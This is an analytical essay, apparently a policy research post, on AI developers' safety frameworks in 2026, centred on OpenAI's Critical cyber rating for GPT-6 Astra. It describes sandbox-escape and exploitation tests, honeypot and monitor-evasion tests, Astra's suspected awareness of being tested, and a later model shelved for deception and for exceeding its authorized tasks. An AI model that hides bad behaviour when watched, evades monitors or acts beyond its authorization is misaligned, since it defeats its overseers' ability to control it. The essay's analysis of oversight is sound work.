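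The finding about Astra came on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI announced the next day that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and that it was pausing only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI also told the US government that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The same week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing its research to improve security.

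On 18 August, many of OpenAI's Astra and cyber-related workloads were still paused, as was its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company was using smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards before committing to the large one. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and, in the same announcement, judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organizations, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised access to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days.

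| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach |
| Astra work without the stricter controls | Paused it from 7 August until it met them |
| Large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Held it back until 28 August |
| Smaller-scale training and tests | Continued them under stricter controls after the two-week pause |
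| Some small experimental training runs | Still had them on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first finding and only two days after the model was formally rated Critical.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

Astra's best-known test result, on ExploitBench, is also one of the least informative. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but the company suspected that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and succeeded with that.

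OpenAI then built a version with 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less output to do it. It also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

In other tests, the gap between the two models was large:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
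| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, with four attempts at each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used in OpenAI's own barriers | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Sandbox Bench bears most directly on the halt rule, because it suggests what Astra might do to the company developing it. All but one of the flaws in the test were previously unknown. OpenAI surrounds this type of software with further barriers, but a model that can break nearly half of the test's targets could plausibly get through the first layer of a training environment.

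The threshold concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems, so the strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's expert-led tests. Staff gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, and let it use up to 64 subagents (AI helpers that each work on part of a task). The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas.

Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realized that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours.

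Irregular, a security company that ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that would let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used system. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

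OpenAI's definition requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, or entirely new attack strategies against hardened targets. Astra defeated two important systems, a browser and an operating system, and Irregular's results do not clearly add to them, so the rating involved some extrapolation. It was still the right decision, because a model that can defeat two such different systems in under two days each, without advice, can probably defeat others, and rating it too low would have been more dangerous than rating it too high. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI, accepted the rating in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*.

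### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against Astra acting on its own. The severe outcomes OpenAI considered included a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that would cost billions of dollars.

The first defence against malicious users is the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests that attackers had designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each such request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten would still get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds filters that can block an answer, and it can restrict or ban accounts.

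Tests of the combined defences went better. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden help without weakening the model's ability to do the work, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

OpenAI also limits who can use Astra's strongest cyber abilities. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that required writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92% under the settings for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected these limits to block some legitimate defensive work. The limits also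 make OpenAI's vetting a central safeguard, since an attacker who took over an approved account would face far fewer refusals.

The evidence about Astra acting on its own is harder to interpret. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking test involved in the Hugging Face breach and added honeypots, which are tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the honeypots in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

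Mowshowitz found this sudden drop to zero alarming. Astra would almost certainly have been caught breaking the rules in these tests, so a model that merely avoided getting caught would have behaved as well as one that respected the rules. Mowshowitz would have welcomed a reduction of 50% to 75%, but found larger reductions increasingly suspicious.

The underlying concern is sound because Astra is better than Sol at hiding its reasoning, although the exact cut-off is arbitrary and a test is of little use if both bad and perfect scores count against the model. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in about 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for Sol. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. Tests that Astra could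 not recognize would provide more convincing evidence, as would finding out why its behaviour had changed.

According to the system card, OpenAI also encrypted Astra's checkpoints, required each version to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, and initially restricted its use inside the company. For outside customers, OpenAI introduced monitoring that can pause a task if the model seems to be acting without authorization, although for some requests from developers' own programs the monitor can only send an alert.

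This document is the closest thing to a published Critical standard, because it summarizes the internal Safeguards Report that OpenAI's leadership relied on when approving the release. But it describes what the company did for one model and does not set general criteria that a later Critical model would have to meet.

### The case that the rule worked

The favourable reading of these events rests on four claims:

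1. The halt rule exists to prevent work on a Critical model without adequate safeguards.
2. OpenAI stopped the Astra work that lacked them as soon as it could not rule out Critical.
3. The work that continued had adequate safeguards.
4. The slowdown was costly, so the framework changed what the company did.

OpenAI itself makes most of this case. The Next Web reported that the steps followed the framework's rules for such a capable model. It quoted Boaz Barak, an OpenAI safety researcher, who was proud that the company was erring on the side of caution. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She thought developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which did not require a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered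 the pause a legitimate effort and thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it.

Toner and Freedman approved of the slowdown, which is a weaker claim than saying OpenAI followed its framework. OpenAI's speed is the most persuasive part of the case. It announced restrictions the day after its finding, 25 days before it confirmed the rating. The slowdown was also costly, but much of the cost came from the Hugging Face breach, which would have forced the company to improve its security even without a halt rule.

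The claim that the remaining work was safe enough rests almost entirely on OpenAI's own judgment. OpenAI reported no new breach involving Astra during these weeks, but a few weeks without a breach are weak evidence about the risk of a rare event. If the remaining work had carried a 5% chance of a serious escape, there would still have been a 95% chance of seeing none.

### The case that OpenAI did not follow the rule

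The unfavourable reading starts from the text:

1. A Critical model requires a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.
2. Astra already had Critical capabilities in early August.
3. OpenAI continued some of Astra's development after that.
4. It had not yet specified a Critical standard.

If all four are true, OpenAI broke its rule. Critics have made parts of this argument. Calvin and Johnson applied the same reasoning to the earlier model, and their question about whether Critical safeguards would come first also applies to Astra. Mowshowitz criticized the pauses themselves. OpenAI disclosed in September that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and by 1 September it was starting to use the model to run 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem. Mowshowitz argued that nobody could know that such a new model was aligned,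 and that pauses would not mean much if OpenAI could move to a new generation this quickly.

Astra was probably already Critical in early August, even though OpenAI had not confirmed it. The rule applies once a model reaches the threshold, and a company should not be able to postpone a halt by taking longer over its tests. Some development clearly continued, unless "development" covers only large training runs. OpenAI's best defence is that the smaller runs served partly to assess the model and its safeguards, which a sensible halt would permit.

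The argument therefore depends mostly on whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but in August the published text still described only High safeguards. OpenAI did list stricter controls for Astra on 7 August, and on 18 August it reported that it had defined stronger requirements for its research and started to implement them. An internal document with those requirements could satisfy the rule, since the framework does not require OpenAI to publish it. But OpenAI did not identify the new requirements as the Critical standard in either announcement, so outsiders cannot tell when it met the condition for resuming work, or whether it had done so before the smaller runs continued.

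OpenAI's conduct was therefore defensible under the text, but the company has not shown that it complied. It went further than the halt rule required by acting on a suspicion and requiring each activity to meet the controls before it resumed. However, it stopped only some of the work, which is less than the word "halt" suggests. OpenAI could avoid the same dispute next time by listing the kinds of work that may continue during a halt, and by publishing the standard, with sensitive details removed, before it lifts the halt.

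### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI held back another model for a different reason. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

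This release decision did not depend on the model crossing a new capability threshold. Two models with the same abilities fall on the same side of a capability threshold, even if one is much more likely to misuse those abilities, so developers also need a standard for how their models behave.

The framework partly provides for this, because evidence of alignment is one way to show that a Critical model is safe enough. But it sets no alignment score below which OpenAI must hold a model back, so the decision relied on internal standards that outsiders cannot examine. OpenAI did make a costly decision based on its alignment tests, which is some reason to take Astra's good results seriously. The decision is weaker evidence that the tests would catch a model that hid its bad behaviour, since GPT-6.1 evidently did not hide its own well enough to pass.

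Mowshowitz appears to believe that GPT-6.1 is the internal model OpenAI had been training since 28 August, when it restarted its large run. If so, OpenAI's new requirements let it resume training safely enough for its own purposes but did not ensure that the resulting model was fit for release.

### Anthropic's conditional commitment

Anthropic used to promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios reported that the company dropped this promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy to take account of competitors. Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

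The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A pause by one developer does not stop the others.
2. Careful developers are the ones most likely to pause.
3. If they do, less careful developers will build and sell more of the most capable models.
4. The added risk from those developers is greater than the risk that the pause removes.

The comparison of risks is the most doubtful step. Suppose four careless developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, and a careful one adds 0.2 points. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 4.2 points to 4. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the other four developers' combined risk by more than a twentieth, to above 4.2 points.

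If a careful developer paused, customers might move to careless ones, whose extra revenue would pay for larger models. The careful developer might also lose its influence over the rest of the industry, or its ability to study the newest systems. These effects would probably be small in a pause of a few weeks and much larger in one lasting years. Anthropic's argument therefore fits a long pause with no clear end better than a short delay while staff repair a security system.

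Another objection is that every developer can make the same argument. If five companies each continue because the other four would, none of them stops, even if all five would prefer a joint pause. An unconditional promise could help break this deadlock by giving the others some assurance. Anthropic's answer is coordination, and in June 2026 it called for a global pause in AI development.

The new approach is also arguably more honest. If Anthropic would have abandoned its old promise as soon as a pause became expensive, that promise gave little assurance, and a weaker one that the company will keep may be more useful. However, Anthropic itself judges how dangerous its competitors are, and it earns more if it concludes that it should continue. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision based largely on competitors' risks, which is a useful check, though one within the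 company's own structure.

The two companies' policies seemed to produce different results in August. On 14 August, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. Four days later, OpenAI described its pauses, though Axios noted that neither company was stopping altogether. This does not prove that a halt rule makes a company more cautious, because OpenAI was also recovering from a more serious breach, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold that would have required a similar response.

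OpenAI's experience weakens the claim that a developer cannot slow down unless its competitors do too. The company delayed Astra, kept a large run on hold for weeks, and in early September still released what it called the world's most intelligent model. Freedman expected the length and strength of future efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

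OpenAI's framework also makes an exception for competitors. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must also:

- conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
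- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause is narrower than Anthropic's argument because it applies only in response to something a competitor has already done. It could still weaken the halt rule, because OpenAI could more easily specify safeguards that met a lower standard.

OpenAI relied on the strength of its own safeguards to justify Astra's release and did not use the clause, whose conditions it would have had trouble meeting. Mowshowitz presumed that Astra had the kind of hacking ability already seen in Anthropic's Mythos, so OpenAI might have argued that Astra added little new danger. But it could not easily have claimed that its competitor lacked comparable safeguards, because Anthropic had first limited Mythos Preview to selected partners and then released a safer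 version in June.

One objection to the clause is that the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone else. OpenAI must remain more protective than that developer, but it could do so by only a small margin. The requirement not to meaningfully increase overall risk is a stronger protection, but it can also fail if several companies rely on it. If ten companies each add a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, each might consider its own contribution too small to matter, but together they would add a full percentage point.

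The facts may also be hard to confirm. OpenAI can examine a competitor's public model, but it has no reliable way to know how that competitor isolates training runs or monitors internal agents. Those safeguards matter most during development, so under a strict reading of "rigorously confirm", OpenAI could rarely relax its rules for that stage.

Competition may be a reason to loosen restrictions that prevent misuse by customers, but it is a poor reason to train a Critical model with weaker isolation or monitoring. A criminal who can already use an unguarded model elsewhere gains little from access to a similar one at OpenAI. A misaligned model inside OpenAI, however, is no less dangerous because a competitor is careless. If two companies each have an independent 1% yearly chance of losing control of a model with severe results, the chance that at least one of them does so is almost 2%.

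## Promises to update thresholds before models reach them

OpenAI's halt rule was hard to apply to Astra partly because the company had never published the safeguards a Critical model would need. It had expected to publish them before any model reached that level. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 and withdrew it shortly before the company would probably have had to keep it.

### Why the top levels are unfinished

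A developer writing rules for a model several generations away does not know how that model will work, what people will use it for, or which safeguards will exist by then. A detailed list drawn up too early may require safeguards that prove useless and omit the ones that matter. Companies therefore describe the dangerous ability, say little about the safeguards, and promise to revisit them. OpenAI called its first framework "a living document", and Anthropic says this kind of policy should be "iterative".

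Leaving a capability level unfinished is reasonably safe if a default rule applies when a model reaches that level before it is finished. Without such a rule, the unfinished level leaves a gap in the framework. OpenAI's halt rule should work as a default because it penalizes the company for being late.

Developers can sometimes describe safeguards well in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 protections, about seven months before it first used them. It planned to counter misuse with access controls, filters that act while the model is answering, slower monitoring of finished answers, and rapid repairs after someone finds a jailbreak. Its security plans included decoys, such as fake model weights, to expose intruders. OpenAI outlined its own preparations in June 2025, as its models approached its High capability threshold in biology. Such plans commit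 a company to very little, but they let outsiders point out omissions while there is still time to fix them.

### Four kinds of update

A company that promises to "update" its framework might mean any of four things:

- specifying safeguards for an existing level, as Anthropic did for ASL-3;
- adding a level, as Anthropic did in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states;
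- rewording a threshold, which changes which models cross it;
- loosening a requirement, which reduces what the company must do once a model has crossed.

Specifying safeguards early is nearly always helpful, and so is adding a level. Rewording a threshold can make a framework better or worse, and a company can use it to meet the wording of a promise but not its purpose. Suppose a model becomes Critical when it can break into ten well-defended systems, and a company's next model can break into twelve. If the company raised the threshold to twenty systems one week before the tests, it would have updated its framework before any model reached Critical, but it would also have prevented this model from being classified as Critical.

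### The record so far

| Promise | When it mattered | What the company had published by then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: define the tests for the next level before having models at the current one | May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections | Some higher thresholds, but it had withdrawn the promise in March |
| Anthropic, March 2025: re-evaluate thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards | May 2025, the same release | No revised thresholds until February 2026 |
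| Anthropic, at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5: report on sabotage risk for clearly more capable models | February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | The report |
| OpenAI, April 2025: review the framework at least once a year | April 2026 | No new version, though a review need not produce one |
| OpenAI, April 2025: expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | August and September 2026, Astra | Safeguards for Astra, but no new version |
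| OpenAI, August 2026: revise the framework, with no date | November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra | Apparently no new version |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: update the framework at least once a year | September 2026 | A new version, in April 2026 |

Anthropic's promise to write sabotage reports was easy to check because it specified a document and a trigger. Words such as "review", "re-evaluate" and "evolve" are much looser. A company can do all three in private and change nothing without breaking its promise.

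### OpenAI's missing update

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. This was a forecast rather than a firm commitment, but it gave readers a reason not to worry that the framework's examples of safeguards stopped at High.

The first version of the framework lasted nearly 16 months. The second was also nearly 16 months old on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. A yearly review had fallen due by then, but the framework commits OpenAI only to "review and potentially update" the text.

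OpenAI returned to the subject in its governance framework in May 2026, three months before the Astra finding. That document's top tiers for cyber and biological risks repeat the Critical definitions almost word for word, but it lists no safeguards specific to those tiers. OpenAI would have a weak case for calling this an update. It says the two frameworks together describe its practices, but the governance framework treats the Preparedness Framework as a separate text that OpenAI will continue to develop.

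On 18 August, 11 days after that announcement, OpenAI promised a rewrite. It said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and that it would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, but it gave no date. Axios reported that the rewrite was already under way and, like Constantin, described most of the document as dating from 2023. That makes the text sound older than it was, since the April 2025 change log lists twelve main changes.

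OpenAI then rated Astra Critical and released it under the existing Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its training practices, which may or may not be the rewrite it had announced. In November, it separately published an account of safeguards at each stage. By 5 December, 109 days after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI had apparently not published a new Preparedness Framework.

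The company's expectation therefore proved wrong. OpenAI did put stricter controls on Astra and described them in the system card, but because of the delay, nobody outside the company could compare those controls with a standard written before the model existed. OpenAI chose the safeguards and decided what would count as enough at about the same time, when a release depended on that decision.

OpenAI does deserve credit for leaving its 2025 definition of Critical unchanged and applying it to Astra as written, even though it was debatable whether the model had defeated "many" hardened systems. A timely update that narrowed the definition would have been worse than no update.

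OpenAI could have set a better trigger for specifying the safeguards for Critical by promising to do so by the time it released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. That would have given it a clear deadline. It released the first such model in February 2026, six months before the Astra finding. Anthropic's original scheme worked roughly this way.

### Anthropic's pledge to stay one level ahead

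Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. For example, it had to define the ASL-4 tests before it had an ASL-3 model. This kind of deadline depends on model capabilities, so it arrives sooner if progress speeds up.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, because it thought dangerous capabilities did not fall into neat levels. About seven weeks later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not concluded that the model needed them, so it could have argued that the pledge would not yet have required it to act. But the company was clearly close to the point where it would have had to keep the pledge.

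Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. The release of Opus 4 triggered that promise almost immediately. Anthropic may have re-evaluated the thresholds, but it published no new ones for the next nine months.

Anthropic instead published a narrower security standard in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. Until then, the ASL-3 standard had explicitly excluded only those insiders who were both highly sophisticated and controlled by a state. A new footnote excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones, so the standard did not cover a skilled employee acting alone or an ordinary employee recruited by a foreign government.

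Anthropic called this a minor revision. The new wording may have been a more honest account of what Anthropic's security could achieve. But if a company adjusts a standard to fit its defences just before the standard applies, meeting it is weak evidence that the defences are good enough.

Version 3.0 ended the scheme of levels in February 2026. Along with a new table of thresholds and risk reports, it introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed goals for Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic had met two of these goals by 2 April, launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

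Outsiders can track goals like these more easily than a promise to re-evaluate something. Such goals can also be easier to meet, since launching a project is much less work than completing it. Once the research projects were under way, Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones. Neither goal established what must be in place before a model crosses a threshold, which the 2023 pledge was meant to do.

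Revisions have also become more frequent. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. Some of the recent revisions were small, but readers now have to check dates carefully to know which rule applied to a particular model.

### Google DeepMind's yearly updates

Google DeepMind has relied on regular revision. When it introduced its framework in May 2024, it expected the document to change substantially and aimed to implement it by early 2025. It issued new versions in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. In the September version, the company promised to update the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it had reason to think that the framework or the company's compliance with it had been seriously undermined. The next version came about seven months later, within the promised year.

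A yearly deadline is simple to check, but it stays the same however fast models improve. At the two rates METR estimated, the length of task that models can complete (their time horizon) grows about 7-fold or 17-fold in a year. A developer's models could be far below a threshold at one update and past it before the next. Google DeepMind's provision for earlier updates helps only if the company decides that its framework has serious problems.

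### How Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research has changed more often than any other. Over the same period, the company's models have also come closer to it than to any other threshold.

| Version | What a model had to do | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Lower level: fully automate entry-level AI research. Upper level: dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" | Clarifies, by separating two levels |
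| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Raises the bar, by dropping the lower level |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, measured by progress in AI capabilities overall | Clarifies |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Double the pace compared with both the pace expected without AI's help and the fastest earlier period, or replace the whole research staff | Mostly raises the bar |

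Version 3.0 made the largest change. It replaced a threshold for AI that can do the work of a new recruit with one for far more capable AI that doubles the speed of the whole field. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that confidently ruling out the old threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". A rewrite on that scale must have taken longer than two weeks, so this announcement cannot have prompted it. But Anthropic had given a similar warning when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, so it knew during at least part of the drafting that its models were getting close.

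The change kept some of the protection attached to the lower level. Under the old policy, once a model crossed that level, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Version 3.0 requires risk reports covering all deployed models, and the policy now has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in important roles. Anthropic's duty to examine misalignment therefore became broader in some ways, even though a model now has to be much more capable to count as automating research.

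In version 3.1, Anthropic addressed an ambiguity in its threshold. Some readers had taken a doubling of progress to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is easier to achieve, so for them the change raised the threshold. But Anthropic's reading fits the phrase "AI progress" better, so it seems fair to call the change a clarification.

The baseline had also changed by version 3.4. Anthropic now uses the pace of the fastest sustained period before AI gave much help, instead of the average pace from 2018 to 2024. If progress averaged 1 unit a year over those six years but reached 1.4 in the best stretch, a threshold of double the baseline would rise from 2 units a year to 2.8. The new baseline sensibly prevents an ordinary good year from looking like the effect of automation, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

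Anthropic also requires the trend to look likely to lead to still faster progress, which adds another condition that depends on a forecast. The requirement that automation plausibly explain much of the speedup is closer to a clarification, because the threshold was always about what AI systems could do.

About three months after Anthropic raised the bar in its July revision, the company said in its filing to go public that it might soon meet the test for dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic reworded the threshold to put it out of reach, the new wording did little to achieve that.

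### The case for flexibility

Early thresholds were partly guesses, and some were poor. Anthropic's first policy used placeholder tasks to test whether a model could act autonomously. In 2024 Anthropic replaced them with tasks it considered better, and later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring it to amend the policy first. The policy also called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model. Anthropic found that nobody could predict such a margin with confidence, and in one area its tests had not been designed to measure it.

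OpenAI planned to judge its safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with those safeguards in place, but later called this approach "flawed". If the company had been unable to amend its framework, it would have had to keep using that method.

Strict amendment rules could also make frameworks vaguer. If a company can never correct a threshold, its lawyers will want wording that no model clearly crosses. A company that can fix mistakes has less reason to avoid precise numbers.

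This argument works best for tests and safeguards, where new evidence often reveals a better method. It is less convincing for the thresholds themselves, which concern harm to the public, such as whether a novice could build a weapon with a model's help or whether a model could break into a power station. Whether a model can do these things may become easier to measure, but the harm does not become more acceptable when a model gets close to causing it.

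### The case against late changes

Critics can object to late changes without showing bad faith. A company learns most about a threshold when a model approaches it, which is also when the threshold starts to cost money. Staff who have worked on a model for months may sincerely come to believe that the old wording was too broad, and the company then loosens the rule in exactly the situation it was written for.

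Anthropic made three of its changes close to when it had to apply the rules in question. It narrowed its security standard eight days before first using it. It dropped the threshold for entry-level research when it was becoming hard to show that its models fell below it. In May 2026 it narrowed the threshold for novel weapons, a month before judging that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach it.

Each change has a plausible justification, but the set is more worrying because all three reduced what Anthropic had to do or made a threshold harder to cross. If the company had only been learning from experience, some of the late changes should have tightened the rules. Three cases cannot prove much, however, because even if each change had been equally likely to tighten or loosen the rules, all three would have loosened them one time in eight.

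Anthropic has also tightened its policy, mainly in its rules on oversight. In March 2026 it announced more ways for employees to report possible violations, and in April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. These reforms are useful, but they cannot make up for a change that stops a rule from applying.

OpenAI's conduct in August was more encouraging. Under pressure to release Astra, it added controls without redefining Critical. A framework can therefore constrain the company that wrote it to some extent, especially when outsiders have read the definition and are ready to quote it.

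### Making promises harder to escape

At present, companies largely control changes to the frameworks that bind them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and the company's leadership decides on them, as they do for releases. For the governance framework, OpenAI presents important changes to a board committee "for oversight" and publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update.

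OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability. If the same 30-day procedure had covered the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could have loosened a requirement on the day of that announcement and explained the change after the release.

A notice period would delay any change that loosened a requirement or raised a threshold until some time after the company announced it, perhaps 90 days. With a 90-day period, Anthropic would have released Claude Opus 4 under the broader security standard. Its threshold for entry-level research would have stayed in force until 25 May 2026, so the company would have had to apply it to Claude Mythos Preview in April.

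With a notice period, a company that discovers that a threshold is badly wrong would have to follow it for another three months, and a competitor could move ahead in the meantime. People would also disagree about which changes count as loosening, particularly in a complete rewrite like version 3.0. One solution is to apply whichever version is stricter on each point until the period ends, so that changes that add protection could take effect at once.

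Board approval does not reliably prevent late changes. Anthropic's board already had to approve changes to version 2 of the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the late changes still went through. Directors may agree with the company's reasons, or they may lack the technical knowledge to question them. Approval would be a stronger check if someone who had not helped draft the change also gave the directors a written case against it.

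Better change logs would take very little work. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for several small revisions, but its version list has none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which changed much more. So little of the old text survived in version 3.0 that a marked-up comparison would be hard to read, so a table showing what happened to each old commitment would be more useful.

OpenAI's log for April 2025 is informative but incomplete. It does not mention that the company had dropped its promise to test models whenever effective compute more than doubled. It also presents the clause on marginal risk as a way to "clarify" OpenAI's focus, although the clause lets the company lower its required safeguards. Sorting the log's changes into the four kinds described above would make a loosened requirement harder to overlook.

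Companies could go further and judge their newest model by both the old and new wording of a threshold. If the model falls below both versions, the change made no immediate difference and critics have less to worry about. If it crosses only the old one, the company would have to explain why that result no longer matters. Anthropic could have done this for the model it released after each rewording, using tests it had already built.

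Outside reviewers could check that comparison. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which assess whether the company has judged its risks well under the current policy. These reviews would be more useful against late changes if they also covered proposed amendments before those took effect. OpenAI said in August that it intended to involve external organizations as its approach developed, but did not say whether they would see a draft of the new framework or have any power to object.

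## Laws and joint agreements that cover unreleased models

A company can change a voluntary safety framework at any time, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York and the European Union have related rules. Many of these legal duties still begin only when a company releases a model.

| Event | Where | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer has a frontier model, released or not | California | Publish a framework and follow it |
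| | New York, from 1 January 2027 | Register with the state and publish a framework |
| It learns that a model will pass the EU's compute threshold | European Union | Notify the European Commission within two weeks |
| It assesses the risk from using a model in-house | California | Send the state a summary |
| A critical safety incident occurs | California | Report it within 15 days |
| | New York, from 1 January 2027 | Report it within 72 hours |
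| It is about to release a model | California | Publish a transparency report |
| | European Union | Send the regulator a report on the model's risks |
| | United States | Give the government early access, if it agrees to |

### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Because it includes development and storage, the definition also covers models that nobody outside the company has used. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, developers must explain in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights and govern internal use.

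A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models in-house (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges a different schedule. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after its first warning about the model, so a quarterly summary could have reached the state after the release.

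Because of the word "any", this clause covers assessments that a company has made but does not require it to make one, so a company that examines its internal models less has less to report. The framework rule partly closes this gap by requiring a company that has promised to assess internal use to do so.

Legislators made these summaries confidential and removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the final amendments. The same amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, although developers often hire contractors to run their most dangerous tests.

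The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A company at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, and delaying a major model by a week would usually cost it far more than the fine. The penalty applies to each violation, and an official finding would hurt a company's reputation, but a developer that considered only the fine would have little reason to obey an expensive rule.

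The law requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. OpenAI responded to the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that its framework was ambiguous, a defence that would have been harder to make if the framework had been precise.

### New York's RAISE Act

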